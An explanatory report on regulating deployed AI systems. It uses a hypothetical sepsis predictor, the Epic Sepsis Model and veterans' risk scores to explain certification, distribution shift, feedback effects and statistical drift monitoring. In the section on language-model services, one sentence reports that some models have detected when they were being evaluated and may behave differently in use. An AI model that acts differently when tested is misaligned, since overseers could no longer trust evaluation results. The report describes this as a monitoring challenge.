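# Legal Oversight of Deployed AI Systems: Opacity, Drift, Updates and the Limits of One-Time Certification

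## What does an approval or audit of an AI system cover?

Legal oversight of deployed AI systems consists of the rules and procedures that regulators, courts and outside examiners use to hold AI products to a standard while people are using them. Most of it starts from a check at a single moment. A medical regulator reviews diagnostic software before hospitals can buy it, or an employer pays an outside firm to test a hiring tool for bias. The product then stays in use for years, while its maker updates it, its users change their habits and it receives different data. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a think-tank paper, describes the older arrangement as a "checkpoint model", in which authorities assess a system, approve it, and then presume it complies unless something goes visibly wrong. How far anyone can rely on that presumption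 depends on what the check covered.

### Models, systems and the organisations responsible

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a program that converts a patient's blood results into a risk score. An AI system is the model together with everything around it that shapes its behaviour, including instructions, filters, data sources, tools and servers. The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to its preamble, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

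The line between an AI model and an AI system is less settled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" from academic papers and regulatory documents. The AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "model". The paper proposes that a model consists of its architecture (the structure of the computation) and its trained parameters (the numbers that training sets), and that a system adds other components, including an interface. The distinction can determine who is at fault. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the output.

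The law also distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI. The Act defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name (European Commission, *Article 3*). A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses an AI system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that an amendment of July 2026 changed neither definition. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law.

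### Conformity assessment, certification and audit

Conformity assessment is the general term for demonstrating that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes this definition from international standards. The AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's own requirements. A maker may demonstrate conformity itself and sign what the standards call a supplier's declaration of conformity. If an independent body issues the statement instead, it is called a certification.

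An audit gathers evidence through an independent, documented examination of records and facts against stated requirements. It may lead to a certificate or only to a report. An employer that commissions a bias audit of a résumé-screening tool gets findings about that tool, based on the applicants in the auditor's data, but no licence. Certificates also differ in what they cover. A certificate for a company's management system, meaning the way the company runs its quality control or information security, contains no test results for any particular product.

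Approval, in the everyday sense, is a regulator's permission to sell, and it rests on evidence of these kinds.

### A sepsis predictor from training data to the ward

Suppose a company builds software that warns hospital staff when a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software would follow a standard route from development to use, which *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) divides into data collection, design and training, evaluation, approval and deployment.

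The company first collects records of 200,000 admissions to three hospitals between 2019 and 2023, including temperatures, heart rates, blood results and the time of any sepsis diagnosis. The records reflect the patients, laboratory machines and diagnostic habits of those hospitals in those years, and some of that will be out of date before the product goes on sale.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters until its risk scores track the diagnoses. Engineers build software around the model that reads a patient's record every hour, computes a score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. The threshold is part of the system but not of the model, so changing it affects which patients trigger an alert but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

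For the evaluation, the company runs version 1.0 on 20,000 admissions that it kept out of training. Suppose the alert comes before the diagnosis in 80 percent of the sepsis cases and goes off falsely in 10 percent of the other admissions. The company sends these results to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). (US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not the product in this example.) In the EU the file goes to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. *AI in imaging*, an article on the regulation of medical imaging software, points out that the amount of evidence a medical device needs depends on what the company says it does. A claim to help nurses decide whom to look at first would presumably need less evidence than a claim to diagnose sepsis unaided. In March 2025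 the regulator authorises version 1.0 for alerting ward staff.

A fourth hospital, which contributed no records, buys the predictor. From here on a great deal can change, and much of it is outside the company's control:

- The company fixes a bug, retrains the model on newer records, adjusts the threshold or replaces a component from another supplier.
- The hospital buys a new blood analyser, renames a field in its records software so that one measurement arrives blank, or opens a cancer ward whose patients look unlike those in the training data.
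- Nurses who have run to too many false alarms start to walk. Managers begin using the score to allocate intensive-care beds, a purpose for which nobody tested it.
- Doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, or an insurer changes what it pays for.

*The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) explains why the insurer is included. A regulator might approve a product on the understanding that a physician can always overrule it. If the insurer reimburses only the treatment that the software recommends, physicians will rarely overrule it, and the safeguard will have little effect.

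### What the approval establishes

The regulator decided that version 1.0, tested on those 20,000 admissions for use in alerting ward staff, met the standard in March 2025. An audit finding has the same form, but it applies a different standard and usually comes from a different examiner. Neither covers version 1.1, the fourth hospital or the system's performance in 2027. A nurse can rely on the approval in 2027 only if four further things are true.

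1. **The system is the same.** The software on the ward behaves as version 1.0 did in the test.
2. **Its inputs are similar.** The patients and their measurements resemble those in the test data closely enough for the error rates to carry over.
3. **Its use is the same.** Staff use the alert for the purpose, and roughly in the manner, that the regulator had in view.
4. **The test measured what matters.** Good results on the test go with better care for patients.

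The system, its inputs and its use can all change over time, but the test can also be the wrong one from the start, and checking for later changes would not fix that. Gerke and colleagues discuss an example from an FDA paper that is similar to the sepsis predictor. Software monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level and warns of approaching instability. After its maker retrains it, it has the same sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and the same false-alarm rate, but it can warn 15 minutes before instability begins, which the old version could not. The new version is at least as good on every measure, yet staff who see an alert and then see nothing happen for 15 minutes may begin to distrust the alerts and discount them. Gerke and colleagues present this only as a possibility, but they also cite a real case. Computer-aided detection for mammograms spread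 in the United States with financial encouragement from the government's health insurance programmes, and a later study found that physicians performed no better with it, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it.

### Why the check suited manufactured goods

Product law has long relied on checks of this kind, and for many goods the four assumptions are reasonable. For water pipes, for example, a performance standard sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and the method for testing it. A laboratory tests some samples, and the results apply to untested pipes because the factory makes them all from the same material by the same process. A pipe's design doesn't change after installation. Water pressure is similar from town to town, people use the pipe to carry water, and withstanding pressure is most of what a householder wants from it.

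Even for mass-produced goods, regulators seldom relied on the first test alone. Carnahan and Phelps write that certification is usually designed for such goods, with checks meant to show that the factory keeps meeting the standard. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires the bodies that certify radio transmitters to test samples from suppliers or the market after certification. Certification also did not always test the right things. Carnahan and Phelps mention a coffee pot whose safety standard covers the electrical cord but not the heating element.

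Conventional software fits the pattern less well because its makers also issue updates. But programmers write its rules, so a reviewer can compare a program that computes a drug dose from body weight with the formula it is supposed to follow. If the program is correct in one hospital, it is correct in the next. Nobody can write down a formula for detecting approaching sepsis, so the company trained a model. The 80 percent figure therefore depends on both the model and a particular set of patients, and it may not hold for other patients.

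Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), a paper from a US think tank, argues that the FDA, whose review developed around physical devices and software with predictable outputs, still needs testing before sale for AI but can no longer rely on it alone. In Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?*, Troy Tazbaz, a former head of digital health at the FDA, described the practical difficulty when one model spreads to 20 hospital systems, causes harm in one and works well in the other 19. A regulator used to approving or withdrawing a product has no obvious response.

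Three properties of AI systems do most of the damage to the four assumptions:

- **Opacity** means that people cannot readily work out why a model produced a given output. A reviewer who cannot follow the model's reasoning has to depend on test results, and those cover only the cases in the test.
- **Drift** is any change over time in a deployed system's inputs or behaviour compared with what the assessors examined. It undermines the similarity of inputs even when nobody has altered the software, and it has several distinct causes.
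- **System complexity** means that behaviour depends on many interacting parts, often from different suppliers, so a change in any of them can alter the whole.

The assumption that inputs stay similar is probably the most fragile one for the sepsis predictor, but for services built on language models it may be the assumption that the system stays the same. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, points out that such services typically give varying outputs to the same input and combine models with cloud servers, tools and filters. It adds that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. If they do, the test results would be unreliable.

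### The "regulatory lockdown" argument of 2019

Medical regulators met the problem early. In the *Science* essay *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) asked whether a regulator that has found a medical algorithm safe and effective should permit the sale only of the version it reviewed, or permit an algorithm that goes on learning from new data. They called this the "update problem" and observed that it typically does not arise for drugs and ordinary medical devices. Later writers have kept returning to their formulation.

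If an algorithm is locked, the product in use remains the one that was approved. The FDA calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Every AI product that the agency had authorised by the time Gerke and colleagues wrote in 2020 was of this type. Locking also gave makers a reason not to improve their products, because a changed algorithm would probably need another review. A new application takes money and effort, and it also signals that the version already on sale has a deficiency.

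A company can still improve a locked predictor by retraining it and applying again, but this took considerable time and money. González and colleagues report that in July 2023 only seven of 35 notified bodies on one list were offering audits within a year. They also cite a finding that just 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. That figure is consistent with the argument that locking discourages updates but does not prove this, because many of the devices had been on sale for only a few years and may not yet have needed retraining.

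If the sepsis predictor instead keeps learning, adjusting its parameters after each month's admissions, then after the first month the hospital is running software that no regulator has tested. The new version may well be better, but the approval provides no evidence of whether it is.

In the abstract of their manuscript, Babic and colleagues argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks, which come from changes in the data and from the instability of the models. They recommend continuous monitoring of how systems perform in changing environments. They also wanted regulators to put less weight on plans written in advance for future changes to an algorithm, though the FDA has since adopted such plans.

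Gerke and colleagues extended this reasoning a few months later. The surroundings of even a locked algorithm can change, so a regulator that took this seriously would treat every approval as tentative. It might authorise the predictor for one named hospital, with particular trained users, after reviewing staffing, workflow and the local insurers' payment rules, and reassess it later. They concluded that today's regulators lack the expertise, resources and political latitude to do that, and suggested smaller steps, including training for users, trials in the settings where hospitals would use the product, and inspections once it is in use.

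## Why can performance fall when the system has not changed?

Suppose the hospital that bought the sepsis predictor keeps version 1.0 exactly as the regulator authorised it, with the same parameters, threshold and software. The predictor's error rates can still change, because they depend on the patients as well as the model. This general problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use.

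Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient, and y for the correct answer, here whether the patient develops sepsis. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It splits into parts in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The vertical bar means "given". P(x) describes the mix of patients the hospital sees, and P(y | x) is the probability of sepsis in a patient with particular measurements. P(y) is how common sepsis is, and P(x | y) describes the measurements of patients with and without sepsis. A test before sale estimates the model's errors under one joint distribution. When that distribution changes, the effect on the estimate depends on which part changed.

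### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. An employer might train a résumé-screening model on applicants from one city and then start recruiting nationally. Unfamiliar backgrounds become more common, but any given résumé still indicates the same chance of doing the job well. The model will do worse if it learned little about those backgrounds, but may do just as well if it correctly learned how résumés relate to job performance. In both cases, the share of applicants it recommends can change, because that share depends only on the model and P(x). A bias audit that compares selection rates between men and women can therefore go out of date even if the model's error rate hasn't risen for any particular kind of applicant.

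In label shift, the frequency of each label, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, and for some months it flags about that share. In January it flags 5 percent. Pneumonia has become far more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray as before.

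In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists clinical causes of shift, several of which are examples of concept drift. Statins made older models of cardiovascular risk inaccurate, because a patient with the same readings became less likely to fall ill. A formal reclassification of autism changed which patients counted as cases. Even a routine update to hospital records software can redefine a variable, so that the same number in the model's input means something else.

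The categories overlap, because label shift normally changes P(y | x) as well. During an epidemic, for example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia than usual. The term is still useful when a change in label frequency explains the whole shift, because the mathematics is then simple. Lipton and colleagues also pass on the rule of thumb that label shift is the natural assumption when a model infers causes from effects, as in diagnosis, and covariate shift is the natural assumption when it predicts effects from causes.

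### The same alert at 10 percent and at 2 percent prevalence

In its evaluation the sepsis predictor had a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning that it stayed silent for 90 percent of the patients without sepsis. Suppose one hospital has sepsis in 10 percent of admissions and another in 2 percent, and the disease looks the same in both. Per 1,000 admissions, the results are:

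| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Share of silent cases that are truly free of sepsis | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. It equals sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)), where s is sensitivity, c is specificity and p is prevalence. A nurse who answers seven alerts finds about three septic patients in the first hospital and one in the second, though both run the same software.

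Sensitivity and specificity carry over because sensitivity is measured only among patients with the disease and specificity only among those without it. Lipton and colleagues prove this by noting that the model's output depends on disease status, y, only through the patient's data, x. If P(x | y) stays the same, so does the distribution of outputs given y. They then use the same reasoning to estimate prevalence from the model's outputs. With these error rates, an alert rate of 11.4 percent implies a prevalence of 2 percent, which can be calculated without diagnosing the new patients.

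A legal claim depends on how the system's performance was described. "Detects 80 percent of sepsis cases" and "gives false alarms for 10 percent of patients without sepsis" both remain true at the second hospital. "About half of alerts are correct" does not, and neither does a percentage risk shown on the screen or a judgement that the benefit justifies the nurses' time. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so the system would do better against a contractual minimum for accuracy even though its alerts had become much less useful. If a regulator set a minimum PPV instead, an unchanged product could fall out of compliance because fewer people were ill.

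This assumes pure label shift. In practice, hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have sicker patients, so sensitivity and specificity can change too.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Data can also shift because of the system itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey, credits a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues with founding the study of such effects, and starts from results that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon published in the 1950s. Ordinary machine learning looks for the parameters θ that give the smallest average error on a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution D(θ) depends on the parameters. If a company deploys a model, collects the resulting data and retrains, using the second model changes the data again. If the process settles, the final model is "performatively stable", meaning it is the best available for the data that its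 own use generates. Another model might still have a lower average error on the data that its own use would generate.

In hiring, once applicants learn which phrases a screening model rewards, they add them, and the phrases become weaker evidence of ability. The employer also observes job performance only for the people it hires, so its next training data will lack information about how the rejected applicants would have done. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of this literature, proposes that organisations grade a model by how strongly it can change its surroundings and how severe those changes would be.

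In medicine, the feedback is often the purpose of the product. Staff use a sepsis alert, for example, to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose that at the first hospital, early treatment averts sepsis in half of the 80 patients whom the system correctly flags. The records now show 60 cases of sepsis, of which the system flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 67 percent instead of 80 percent, and its PPV 24 percent instead of 47 percent. If treatment worked for all 80, the only recorded cases would be the 20 that the system missed, and its measured sensitivity would be zero.

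Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. In one set of simulations, the model's true performance never changed, but when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the observed sensitivity had a relative error of about 40 percent and the observed PPV one of about 65 percent. They warn that a hospital could respond by abandoning a model that works. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would give a fair measurement, but this becomes hard to defend once the alerts are part of standard care. They instead estimate how many outcomes the additional treatment prevented and add them back. This method recovered the true figures in simulation, but it depends on the untestable assumption that the analysts have accounted for everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

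*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another approach, "prediction under intervention", in which the model instead estimates what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Developers would ideally train such models on data from randomised trials, which is much scarcer than hospital records.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known field case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's health system in 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis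 a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Epic model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while sending alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the gap reflects what its original test measured and is not evidence of decline. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed on the definition and timing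 of sepsis.

The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a university summary of a study of nine networked hospitals, reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences in prevalence alone cannot explain this range, because AUC, like sensitivity, does not depend on how common the disease is. The patients themselves or the researchers' definitions of sepsis must have differed.

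The sepsis model's alerts then increased when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in four health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Total alerts rose by 43 percent, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

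Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that made this decision, write that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues are more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and this could explain the higher share of alerts even if the link between fever and sepsis had not changed. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts don't show which explanation is right. The shutdown may have been sensible under either explanation, because even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward, and the hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

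Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original.

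Transfer between health systems remains a problem for the new version. To catch 60 percent of cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37. At those settings, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. A threshold that an assessor had checked at one site would have given quite different results at another, even though every site had adjusted the model to its own records. The study's data begin at installation, so they provide little evidence about whether the improvement will last.

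Feedback from the alerts may have made these results look better than they were. The study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Ansari and colleagues simulated a bias in the opposite direction. The 2026 team found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after installation, which is some evidence against this bias.

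### How much do unchanged models decline?

The largest body of evidence on decline over time comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which uses a score to estimate each patient's chance of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied one fixed version of the score to 27.8 million yearly observations, focusing mainly on the tenth of patients with the highest scores. In that group, the positive predictive value (PPV) fell from 18.3 percent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 percent for the 2020 scores, and they estimated that the number of false positives rose by 18,288 people.

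Nearly all of that fall occurred because the outcome became rarer, going from 3.8 to 3.0 percent of patients, while sensitivity stayed at about 48 percent. When a system always flags the top tenth of patients, its PPV equals sensitivity times prevalence divided by 0.1. With the 2016 sensitivity and the 2020 prevalence, PPV would be about 14.4 percent. The lower prevalence would also explain why the drift persisted when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the variables they had linked to the drift.

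They associate the drift mainly with the pandemic, but the outcome rate had already dropped from 3.9 to 3.1 percent in the results they measured in March 2020, when COVID-19 was only beginning to reach American hospitals. A lower rate also does not necessarily mean that veterans were healthier, because admission depends partly on decisions by doctors and hospitals.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained or adjusted them during the study, yet the performance of all four departed from their validation results. Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, often worsened before the systems became noticeably worse at ranking patients. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and other signs of changed workflow than with changes in the patient population.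 These associations do not establish causes, and four systems at one organisation are a small base for generalising, but the findings fit Finlayson and colleagues' emphasis on software and clinical practice as sources of shift.

Some models hold up well, so it is reasonable to object that all this overstates the danger. The veterans' score itself showed no significant drift on any measure between 2016 and 2018. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, trained a separate model on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.88 for the 2017 model. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* found a statistically significant but modest fall in AUC when a model that predicts death after surgery went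 into live use.

These results are evidence against assuming that a medical model goes stale within a year or two. They are weaker evidence that its alerts remain as useful as before, because the Hong Kong and surgical findings rest on AUC, which can stay constant while PPV drops from 47 to 14 percent. The Hong Kong study was also retrospective, and no clinicians acted on the predictions, so there could be no feedback. The veterans' score is probably the most instructive case for an overseer, because it was steady for two years and then lost much of its PPV in a single year. A reassessment at a fixed interval could easily have taken place just before the drop.

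None of these studies follows a representative sample of deployed products, so they cannot give a general rate of decline. The FDA (2025) is still looking for methods, and sought public comment until 1 December 2025 on how to detect, assess and mitigate changes in the performance of AI medical devices in use.

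## How is drift detected, and what does monitoring miss?

A hospital that runs the sepsis predictor can look for drift in two ways. It can compare its current patients with earlier ones, which is easy because it already has their measurements. It can also check the predictor's alerts against confirmed diagnoses, which measures performance directly but requires someone to establish which patients had sepsis.

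### Comparing new patients with a reference sample

The hospital first chooses a reference sample to compare its patients with. If it uses the patients from the company's original evaluation, it learns whether its patients resemble those whose data supported the approval. If it uses its own first six months of admissions, it learns whether anything has changed since installation, but it will miss a mismatch that was there from the start. A reference sample taken only in summer will make normal seasonal differences look like drift every winter.

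The hospital then collects a new batch, say last month's 500 admissions, and runs a two-sample test on each feature, meaning each measurement the model receives. Such a test calculates how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an empirical comparison of detection methods, use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for this. Let F(z) be the share of patients whose value is z or lower. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples:

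D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the feature is lactate, a blood measurement that often rises in sepsis. In a reference sample of 1,000 patients, 60 percent have a level of 2 or lower, compared with 48 percent in the new batch. This is the largest gap at any lactate level, so D is 0.12. With samples of these sizes, chance would produce a D above 0.074 about 5 percent of the time, so the test flags lactate.

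The predictor uses many features, however, and each test can raise a false flag. If the hospital tests 34 independent features at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false flag is 83 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests K, so a feature counts as shifted only if its p-value is below α/K, here about 0.0015. The lactate gap must now exceed 0.104, which it still does. In a batch of only 25 patients, it would have to exceed about 0.38, so the corrected test has very little power on small batches.

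Large batches have the opposite problem. With 100,000 patients in each sample, a gap of less than one percentage point is statistically significant but probably irrelevant to care. The hospital therefore needs an alarm threshold based on how much change matters, such as a minimum gap or a minimum share of shifted features.

Staff who investigate an alarm might find a renamed data field, a new blood analyser or a real change in who is ill. Input tests are well suited to detecting the first two, and Kopanitsa's four systems suggest that such faults deserve attention. To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues propose training a second model to tell new cases from old ones, having an expert label the cases it most confidently identifies as new, and checking the original model's accuracy on those. This focuses expert time on the cases most likely to be a problem, but it does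 not estimate accuracy across all patients.

Testing features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. Fever and a fast heart rate might each be as common as before but no longer occur in the same patients. In experiments mainly on image datasets, Rabanser and colleagues got the best results by passing the data through an existing classifier and testing its outputs. Here, that would mean comparing the predictor's risk scores from month to month.

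### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to a single test, so a hospital that runs an independent test every week has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing changes. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried what the paper calls the industry default, which repeats a test on a rolling window of recent data with every new observation. This method raised false alarms on 75 percent of data streams in which nothing had changed.

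One remedy is to divide the 5 percent false-alarm rate among all the planned checks, as in the Bonferroni correction. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that this greatly reduces the power to detect real shifts, because it ignores the overlap between successive checks. They instead use a sequential test, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, regardless of the number of checks.

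The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, before each new case, bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed and the odds are fair, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A hospital that raises the alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. If the error rate has risen, the bets tend to pay off and the money grows.

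Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this to a model's error rate. They compute an upper bound U on the error rate in the original test, and after t cases in use a lower bound L(t) that holds at all times simultaneously. The alarm goes off when

L(t) > U + ε

where ε is the increase the user is willing to tolerate, such as five percentage points. A shift that leaves the error rate within this tolerance should not trigger an alarm.

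If conditions keep changing, L(t) refers to the average error since deployment, so a long record of low error can delay the alarm when performance suddenly declines. Starting a new test at every time point avoids this delay, but false alarms will then happen eventually. The guarantee now covers the average wait before a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ observations if each test has false-alarm probability δ. A hospital that wants an average of at least 1,000 patients between false alarms would set δ at 0.001.

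### What input tests cannot detect

Input tests look for changes in P(x), the mix of patients, while concept drift changes P(y | x), the correct answer for a given patient. If doctors adopt a broader definition of sepsis on Monday, the predictor may start missing far more cases. But Monday's patients have the same measurements and risk scores as Sunday's, so comparing inputs or outputs won't reveal the change, however many patients are included.

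Some drift detection methods offer guarantees without needing labels, meaning confirmed correct answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its method flags harmful shifts and does not flag harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. A hospital would generally need labels to check whether those assumptions hold.

Labels often arrive late. It takes 90 days to check a score that predicts death within 90 days. Labels are also collected unevenly. An employer gets none for the applicants it rejected, and sepsis alerts that prompt extra tests can inflate the measured sensitivity. If a patient goes home and falls ill elsewhere, the hospital may never get a label. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the scarcity of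 labels as an open problem at every stage of monitoring.

### How many labels does a performance check need?

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 80 to 75 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. For a two-sided test, the approximate number of true sepsis cases it needs is

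n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ = 0.80 and p₁ = 0.75, n is about 530. Only patients with sepsis count towards sensitivity, so at 2 percent prevalence the hospital must determine whether about 26,500 patients had sepsis to find that many cases. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each record, that would take more than two years of full-time work. The figure of 530 assumes that the original 80 percent is exact. To compare two samples of equal size instead, the hospital would need about 1,100 sepsis cases in each.

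A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year and 2 percent prevalence has 200 sepsis cases a year. The results for such a hospital, and for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of its patients, are:

| | Whole hospital | Subgroup (10% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases per year | 200 | 20 |
| Time to collect 530 cases | 2 years 8 months | More than 26 years |
| Sensitivity must fall from 80% to this for reliable detection within a year | About 72% | Roughly 53% |

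A serious failure in a subgroup can also barely change the average, as Dolin and colleagues point out. If sensitivity fell from 80 to 50 percent in this subgroup and stayed the same for everyone else, overall sensitivity would fall only to 77 percent. The hospital would probably not detect that drop within a year.

Checking only the patients who triggered alerts takes much less work. At 2 percent prevalence, about 540 alerts would be enough to detect a fall in positive predictive value from 14 to 10 percent, and the hospital would accumulate those in fewer than 5,000 admissions. But this check leaves out the patients the predictor missed, who are the main concern with a sepsis alarm.

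Pooling data helps more. A company with 50 such hospitals would collect 530 sepsis cases in under three weeks, if all of them confirmed and shared their diagnoses. The pooled figure could still hide a failure at one hospital, which is what worried Tazbaz, the former FDA official. Another option is prediction-powered monitoring, which combines many easily produced automated estimates with a small number of labels that are hard to obtain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this idea to build a sequential alarm for a model's error rate. How much the estimates reduce the number of labels needed depends on how accurate they are.

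### AEGIS: from a drift score to a decision

When monitoring detects a shift, the maker still has to decide what to do. In *AEGIS* (*npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026), Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues present a method for turning monitoring results into decisions about medical models that their makers retrain repeatedly. They designed it partly to support predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), through which the FDA authorises later changes to a device in advance.

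AEGIS has three modules. The retraining module manages a growing training set, a fixed "Golden" test set that never enters training, and the newest batch of patients, which serves as a test for drift and then joins the training set. The monitoring module computes performance, fairness and drift. In the sepsis experiment, the drift score is the share of 34 features that Bonferroni-corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests flag as shifted. The decision module then applies these rules to each newly trained candidate, in order:

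1. Reject it if sensitivity on the Golden set is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model.
3. Approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 or there is a concern about fairness or explainability.
4. Otherwise approve it.

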